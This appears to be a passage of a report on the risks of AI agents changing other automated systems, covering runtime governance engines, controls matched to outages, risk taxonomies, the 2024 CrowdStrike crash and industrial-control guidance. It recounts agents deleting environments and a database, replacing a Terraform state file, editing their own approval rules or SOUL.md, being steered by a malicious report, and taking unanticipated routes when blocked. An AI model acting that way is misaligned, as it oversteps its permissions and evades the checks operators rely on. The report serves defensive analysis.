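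People still have to describe what they want, which is harder than it looks. If the description is wrong, even a perfect check against it would approve the wrong change. In the example, "move the traffic to the new route" could mean that every possible path along that route must be in use, or that any one of them will do. The engineers didn't specify which in their original request.

It is unclear whether Rela would have caught Rogers's mistake. A clean-up is very simple to describe, since nothing should change, and Rela would have flagged the extra routes if they had sent any traffic along a new path. But Rela compares paths, and Rogers's routers failed because they ran out of memory. A check on the number of routes each router would receive would have been more relevant.

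Verification also has to happen at the right time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network operations, argues that when software continually reconfigures a network, the check must run where changes are written, not only offline. Otherwise the network may have changed since the check, as it had when Amazon's old plan took effect. Agents can do some of the checking. In *Aether* (2026), they run verification tools on a digital copy of the network and guide an engineer through the results. This division of work seems sensible, provided that the tool's result determines whether a change passes and an agent cannot override it.

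### Judging a whole path of actions

Rela judges the result of one change, whereas *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes judging each action in light of everything the agent has already done. Reading a confidential database and emailing a customer may each be fine, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Inspecting either action alone would not reveal this.

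They call the sequence of an agent's actions its path. Before each new action, a separate program called a policy engine applies a set of rules, each of which has this form:

**chance of a violation = π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared records)**

The shared records cover the organisation's other agents, so a rule can also detect when two agents together break a restriction. The engine lets the action proceed, pauses it for a hint or a person's decision, or blocks it. Each rule must return the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

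Ordinary access control is a special case of the formula that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can only allow "destroy" always or never. A path rule could block "destroy" if the state file has changed since a person last read Terraform's list of deletions, which would probably have saved the DataTalks.Club database. Written instructions to the agent make a bad action less likely but cannot prevent it, so they are not a case of the formula.

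Human approval becomes one more step in the path, and Kaptein and colleagues consider it valuable but incomplete. A busy reviewer may approve without much thought, the path may already contain a violation, and a series of harmless-looking steps can lead an agent to the point of approval.

The proposal depends on recording the right steps. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent replaced the state file by unpacking an archive. If the engine had recorded only "unpack archive", the rule could not have applied. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for code that an agent writes and then runs as a single step. Because the method follows agents and their tasks, the engine also would not have connected the steps in Knight's sequence, which many people carried out separately from 2003 to 2012.

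One of their sample rules would affect agents that rewrite themselves. The engine stores a fingerprint of each agent's definition and won't start an agent whose definition has changed until somebody registers the new version. This would catch an edit to OpenClaw's SOUL.md. The owner would have to choose whether the fingerprint also covers memory. Covering it would mean registering the agent again almost every day, but without it the agent's behavior could still drift as its memory changes.

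Combining many rules causes another difficulty. The engine's overall score is

**1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)**

If 20 rules each give an action a 5% chance of violation, the combined score is 64%, and the engine might block the action even though its score on every individual rule is low. The formula gives a true probability only if violations of different rules are independent, and violations of rules about similar dangers seldom are.

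The engine is itself an automated system, and a bad rule could affect every agent because new rules take effect for all of them immediately, much as Cloudflare's configuration changes reached every server. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a mode that only logs their verdicts. They also want all agents to stop if the engine fails. That is safe for an agent that handles customer records, but it could leave a repair agent idle during the outage it was meant to fix.

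The paper reports no experiments, and at least two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which develops such an engine. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with actual violations.

### Which controls would have helped

The next table matches seven controls to the incidents. Rate limits here include limits on how much a system will accept or change at once.

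| Control | Would probably have stopped | Limited the harm, or would have | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Kiro, Cline, DataTalks.Club | | Amazon's own account for Kiro; inference for the others |
| Version check at the moment of writing | Amazon DNS | | Inference, since AWS has not described its fix |
| Staged rollout | | All three Cloudflare outages, Google | Cloudflare for 2025, Tuber and Trumic for February; inference for Google |
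| Undo | | Cloudflare in December, DataTalks.Club, Flux cluster | What happened in each case |
| Dual authorisation | Knight, perhaps Kiro and DataTalks.Club | | SEC for Knight; inference for the others |
| Rate limits | Rogers | Knight, Google, Cloudflare in February | Xona Partners for Rogers, Tuber and Trumic for February; inference for the others |
| Independent monitoring | Knight | Cline, Cloudflare in February | SEC for Knight; inference for the others |

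Even the sourced entries are judgements about something that did not happen. The SEC wrote that a second check at Knight could have found the missed server, and that connecting the automatic emails to Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. The essay on Kitchen Soap warned against this kind of reasoning. Experiments directly support only two of the controls. Version checks produced a correct canary in the Kubernetes test, and undo helped STRATUS on one of its two test suites.

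Staged rollout does not prevent any of the failures in the table, because some part of the system always has to receive the bad change first. It also would not have limited the damage at Rogers, where a single distribution router sent enough routes to bring down the core. Undoing the change made matters worse at Knight, and Xona Partners could not say whether automatic rollback would have worked on Rogers's distribution routers.

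A limit needs a sensible value and a safe response when it is reached. Cloudflare's bot software had a limit of 200 features, and reaching it crashed the program. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown but had not applied one to the router that needed it. A footnote in the SEC order says the firm had a shutdown that stopped certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

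Narrow permissions would probably have stopped three of the four incidents involving AI agents but none of the other seven, in which the people and programs had good reason to have the access they used. The difference may arise because most companies are still new to using agents. If they tighten agents' permissions, the remaining failures will probably look more like those at Rogers and Cloudflare, where someone with proper authority made a change whose effects nobody foresaw.

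Of these controls, only dual authorisation and independent monitoring of confirmed fraud would be likely to catch the loosened fraud rule.

### What AI agents add

As far as the published accounts show, seven of the eleven incidents involved no AI agents, and each of the six ways of getting past review occurred without one. The other four incidents are too few to show whether agents fail more often than people. The differences below come from those four cases and from argument, not measurement.

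The agent in the Flux case submitted its edit before the engineer could press Escape. Such speed is only partly new, because Cloudflare's configuration system already reached most servers within seconds. Agents act more slowly than ordinary scripts, but they have mainly sped up deciding on a change and writing it, which used to have to wait for a person.

Agents also increase the number of changes. Cloudflare's bot software was already producing a file every five minutes without anyone approving each one. Those files all came from the same query, so one good test could have covered them. Agents' changes differ from one another, so a test written for one may not suit the next.

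The clearest difference is that the agents chose methods nobody had asked for. Cloudflare's clean-up task did the wrong thing, but its code specified every step, and it would have done the same again in the same conditions. Claude Code tried one way of removing the duplicates and, when that failed, picked another. Kaptein and colleagues argue that no one can verify an agent's behaviour in advance, because it may take a different path each time it does the same task. They add that blocking one path may lead the agent to take another that nobody anticipated, such as writing its own program to send email when the approved tool refuses.

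Ordinary software can be unpredictable too, as Amazon's DNS failure showed, but Amazon's engineers built a formal model of the states their system could reach. Nobody can yet do the same for the plans a language model might come up with.

Outsiders can also steer an agent through the material it reads. Attackers have long exploited programs that mishandle text from strangers, but programmers can usually correct the faulty code. An assistant that answers strangers' messages has to respond to what they ask, so there is no single faulty line to correct. Cline's maintainers could not have guaranteed that their assistant would ignore every malicious report, but they could have denied it access to anything that led to the credentials for publishing new versions.

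## Whether this is a separate category of risk

An AI agent's write access to other automated systems may need its own risk category, or it may be an existing risk with a new source. The answer matters because companies and auditors use lists of risks to decide what to test and who is responsible for it. At least 74 such lists already exist, according to a count cited in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026).

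### Three tests for a category

A new category is useful if it passes three tests:

- Its failures share a way of going wrong that sets them apart from other failures.
- They need controls that other failures do not.
- Knowing about the category changes what a sensible person does first.

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, splits a risk on its list if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together.

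The candidate category here consists of second-order changes by AI agents that cause harm through the later decisions of the system they changed.

### The case against

In the May 2026 guidance hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the six security agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware and face many of the same threats. As companies build AI into more of their systems, AI risks become harder to separate from other risks. A separate category could even do harm if a company assigned it to an AI team with no authority over who can edit a router, while the people who run change control assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

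Ordinary scripts can do the same damage as AI agents if they have the same permissions. Cloudflare's clean-up task withdrew about 1,100 customer prefixes without any AI, and a short script with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the environment that Kiro deleted.

The controls also predate AI agents. They include staged rollouts, rollbacks, version checks, dual authorisation and the Simplex design, which has a simple, trusted fallback.

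The boundary of the category is also unclear. If it includes every action that changes something a program will read later, it includes almost everything an agent does. For example, when a shop's agent refunds a customer, the accounting software reads the refund, and a fraud filter may count it when assessing the customer's next purchase.

### The case for

An agent's authority to change other systems does not depend on how capable its model is. Tan contrasts grading AI by revision authority with grading it by how much intelligence a problem demands or by how good the AI is at systems research. Suppose a bank lets an old, cheap model change its fraud rules and uses a leading model only to answer questions at a help desk. Ranking the two by ability would make the help desk model seem more dangerous, even though it cannot affect payments.

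How many times an automated system applies an agent's change also affects which agents need the closest monitoring. An agent that edits the fraud cut-off once a week acts far less often than one that pays 300 refunds a day, but at 50,000 payments a day, each weekly edit applies to 350,000 payments. A ranking based only on the number of actions would put the refund agent first.

When an agent changes a rule that another system follows, the change outlasts the agent's session, so an incident plan that only shuts off the agent would not stop the losses. Staff have to restore the old rule or halt the system that follows the new one, and for that they need a record of what the agent changed and where.

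Finally, an agent can alter the checks on later changes, whereas one wrong refund leaves the next refund as well protected as before.

### How each side can answer

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and reply that it is true of changes in general. An engineer's edit to the fraud cut-off also applies to 350,000 payments and stays in force after the engineer has stopped working. On this view, agents belong in an existing category, change control.

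Supporters of a separate category can answer that change control may miss much of what agents change. NIST's catalogue leaves each organisation to decide which changes to control, and a company may not think to list an agent's notes, its SOUL.md file or the number sequences it generates to train another model. The comparison with scripts is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can read a script to see which of its permissions it will use, but an agent may use any permission it has.

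Supporters of a separate category can address its blurred boundary by asking how many later decisions the changed item governs. A refund record affects a few, while a refund rule determines every refund decision. This is a difference of degree, but companies already distinguish high impact from low impact, which is also a difference of degree.

The agencies' own guidance partly supports treating this as a separate category. In it, the agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that existing lists of threats may miss some attacks unique to agents. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for studying how the parts of a system control one another, because agents' risks often come from interactions rather than from a flaw in one part. A second-order change is an interaction of this kind.

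The strongest reason to treat write access to other automated systems as a separate category of risk is that a harmful change calls for a different first response than a harmful act. The resulting failures are distinct from agents' other failures but not from other failed changes. Controls give the least support for a separate category, because the main gap is that companies have not applied existing controls to agents. Overall, this supports a label within change control more than a separate discipline. A company's register of agents could record which other systems' rules each agent can change, including through credentials it can reach. Tan goes further and asks for an auditable certificate showing that a system has the detector, verification and fallback its level of autonomy requires.

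### Where existing taxonomies put these changes

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's ten categories, which mostly describe how an agent goes wrong or how somebody attacks it, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and poisoned memory.

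The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, comes closer to the subject. It sorts risks partly by what an agent can do (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). One of the capabilities it lists, "System Management", covers adjusting configurations, managing computing resources and handling access controls. The framework's draft register of 46 risks includes two under this capability, misconfiguration and overload.

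Neither list classifies the cases below, so the matches are inferences from the definitions:

| Change | Nearest OWASP category | Nearest risk in Singapore's register |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger steers an assistant, and a Cline release later installs OpenClaw | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Prompt injection through malicious files or data |
| An OpenClaw agent rewrites SOUL.md after reading a forum | Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory |
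| Claude Code replaces a Terraform state file | Tool misuse | Unintended overwriting of files |
| An agent edits its own approval rule | Identity and privilege abuse | Unauthorised privilege escalation |
| An agent raises a fraud cut-off, and a person approves it | Human-agent trust exploitation, if the agent's explanation misled the person | Misconfiguration of system resources |

All five change what an automated system will do later, yet they fall into five different categories on both lists. The split has some merit, since Cline needed better control of credentials and an OpenClaw owner needs better control of files. But none of the categories involves asking how many decisions will follow from the change. OWASP's "cascading failures" comes closest, but it concerns errors that spread from one system to the next, and the raised cut-off stays within one system that applies it repeatedly.

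The fraud case fits the existing categories worst. The agent has permission, nobody has attacked it, and it may have given an honest and sensible reason. Khoo and colleagues define misconfiguration as an incorrect setting that may degrade performance, reliability or security, but a payment system with its cut-off at 940 runs well. Of the controls they suggest, minimum and maximum limits on what an agent may modify could keep the cut-off below 940, but alerts on the system's health would not go off.

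The method could still identify the danger if someone thought to look for it. Organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and must control those above a threshold. In a worked example about an agent that compiles research, late detection of failures scores 2 for both, so it does not have to be controlled. For an agent that edits fraud rules, the same risk should rank near the top.

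OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This principle applies to any kind of change. A later OWASP report, according to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, names infrastructure agents as a type that can affect cloud resources, monitoring and deployment systems. That type would include a repair agent like STRATUS but probably not a help-desk assistant like Cline's, whose reach came from its permissions rather than its job.

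The agent category in Eticas's taxonomy has two parts, one on agents' actions and tool use and one on groups of agents. The published categories have no entry for changes to how other automated systems decide. Eticas has published 32 of its 70 subcategories, and one of the 38 still in development may cover such changes. Two areas that matter for recovery are also unfinished: how a system keeps working after a disruption, and whether an organisation has the skills to run it.

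Auditing second-order changes would also require a different kind of test. In the example that Galdon Clavell and colleagues work through, the tester puts email addresses into a model's input and counts how often the model reveals them. GPT-4 revealed them in none of the trials without examples in the prompt and in 84% of the trials with three examples. The tester only has to check the model's output. To audit an agent that edits fraud rules, the tester would have to measure what the payment system does afterwards, perhaps for weeks. Under Eticas's rule, needing a different method is a reason to list the risk separately.

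### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

An update from the American security company CrowdStrike shows how far one bad change can reach. The company sent it out on July 19, 2024, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and many other organisations. CrowdStrike's own engineers write such updates, and the company's account of the incident mentions no AI agent.

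CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company can send Falcon new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour without changing its code. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed data to these rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.

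One of the rules sent on July 19 did specify something for the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

A checking program had passed the new rule because it, too, was written as if Falcon would receive 21 values. The automated tests also missed the fault, since all 12 cases accepted anything in the 21st field. Microsoft ran certification tests on each new version of Falcon, but those tests could not cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote later. CrowdStrike classed the rules as "configuration data", not code, and did not release this one in stages. It has since introduced staged releases and let customers choose when and where to accept new rules.

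The anonymous case study *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error* reports that CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes after the first crashes. If all 8.5 million computers crashed in that time, the average was about 109,000 a minute. The corrected file could not reach computers that had already crashed, because they could not finish starting up. Staff had to delete the bad file by hand, and many of the computers had encrypted disks that each needed a recovery key. Sending the update to a million more computers took CrowdStrike almost no extra effort, but each one added to the repair work. If four million computers had needed 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken a million hours.

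CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers brought many systems back within hours. By July 29, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number includes computers that never crashed, and it normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it does not show how many were still down.

### What would make a change catastrophic

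The CrowdStrike outage was expensive but not catastrophic, in the sense of causing lasting harm to a whole society. A change would come closer to causing such harm if it reached many systems at once, went unnoticed for some time, damaged the means of recovery, and affected systems that keep people safe.

Simultaneous reach matters even when the average harm stays the same. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 depend on the same update, no hospital fails on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the remaining day. Similarly, Rogers's competitors could not have taken in all its customers at once.

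| Change | Wide reach at once | Noticed late | Damaged means of recovery | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | No | Partly, since staff had to repair crashed computers by hand | Disrupted hospitals |
| Rogers, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, since engineers lost their connection to the routers | Many people could not call emergency services |
| Loosened fraud rule (invented) | Across one company's payments | Yes | No, though a rollback would not return the money | None |

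None of the three meets all four conditions. Wide reach and late detection seldom occur together, because people quickly notice a change that breaks millions of machines. A dormant fault can combine them. The fault caused by CrowdStrike's missing value was on customers' computers from February. Releasing that version more slowly would not have exposed it, because no rule triggered it until July, when it was already on almost all of those computers. An agent that makes many changes a day could leave many such faults behind without intending harm.

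Late detection can also make recovery harder. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an edited rule corrupts its records for 40 days before anyone notices, every remaining backup contains corrupted records.

### AI in industrial control systems

The effect on safety may be greatest in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, sorts the uses of AI by level, from sensors and machinery at the bottom, through controllers and control rooms, to the office network at the top. Companies typically use predictive models at the lower levels, for example to spot a machine that is about to fail, and language models in the office network, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

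The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may be unreliable and can invent false information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to ensure any process using AI can revert to older automation or manual control. They also encourage operators to send data out to the AI so that it needs no lasting access to the control network. Under that arrangement, an agent could recommend a new pressure limit but not set it.

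A person must then judge the recommendation and can easily overlook the worse error, as the guidance's own fictional example shows. In it, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, though a missed failure could be far more dangerous. If an agent had raised the warning threshold across the whole company, staff could miss failures at every site.

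The manual fallback may also weaken over time. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. This loss would not appear in any record of changes, because no one would have edited a setting. The agencies recommend maintaining those skills and training staff to check AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

Operators may acquire AI with write access without asking for it. According to the guidance, manufacturers will probably sell more devices with AI that can modify how equipment is controlled. It advises buyers to demand contracts that give them details of these features and the power to turn them off. The guidance gives no count of sites where AI can already change control settings.

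### What the quick repairs show

In the eleven incidents and the CrowdStrike outage, people stopped the fault or restored most of the service within hours or days. This is good evidence that organisations can recover from serious mistakes under certain conditions. They usually had an earlier version to return to, and somebody who understood the system could reach it, even if that meant going to a router or crashed computer in person.

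However, restoring service does not undo the harm an outage has already caused. When Rogers restored phone service on Saturday, it did not help anyone who had been unable to call an ambulance on Friday.

Twelve recoveries are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If each incident had an independent chance p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of twelve without one would be

**chance = (1 − p)^12**

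If each case had a 22% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve, so the twelve cases alone cannot rule out even a high rate. The longer history of computing is more reassuring. After 3,000 outages without a catastrophe, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.1%. But that record comes from systems that people mostly changed themselves and could often run by hand, so it is a weaker guide to systems where agents make most of the changes. It also leaves out every harmful change that nobody noticed.
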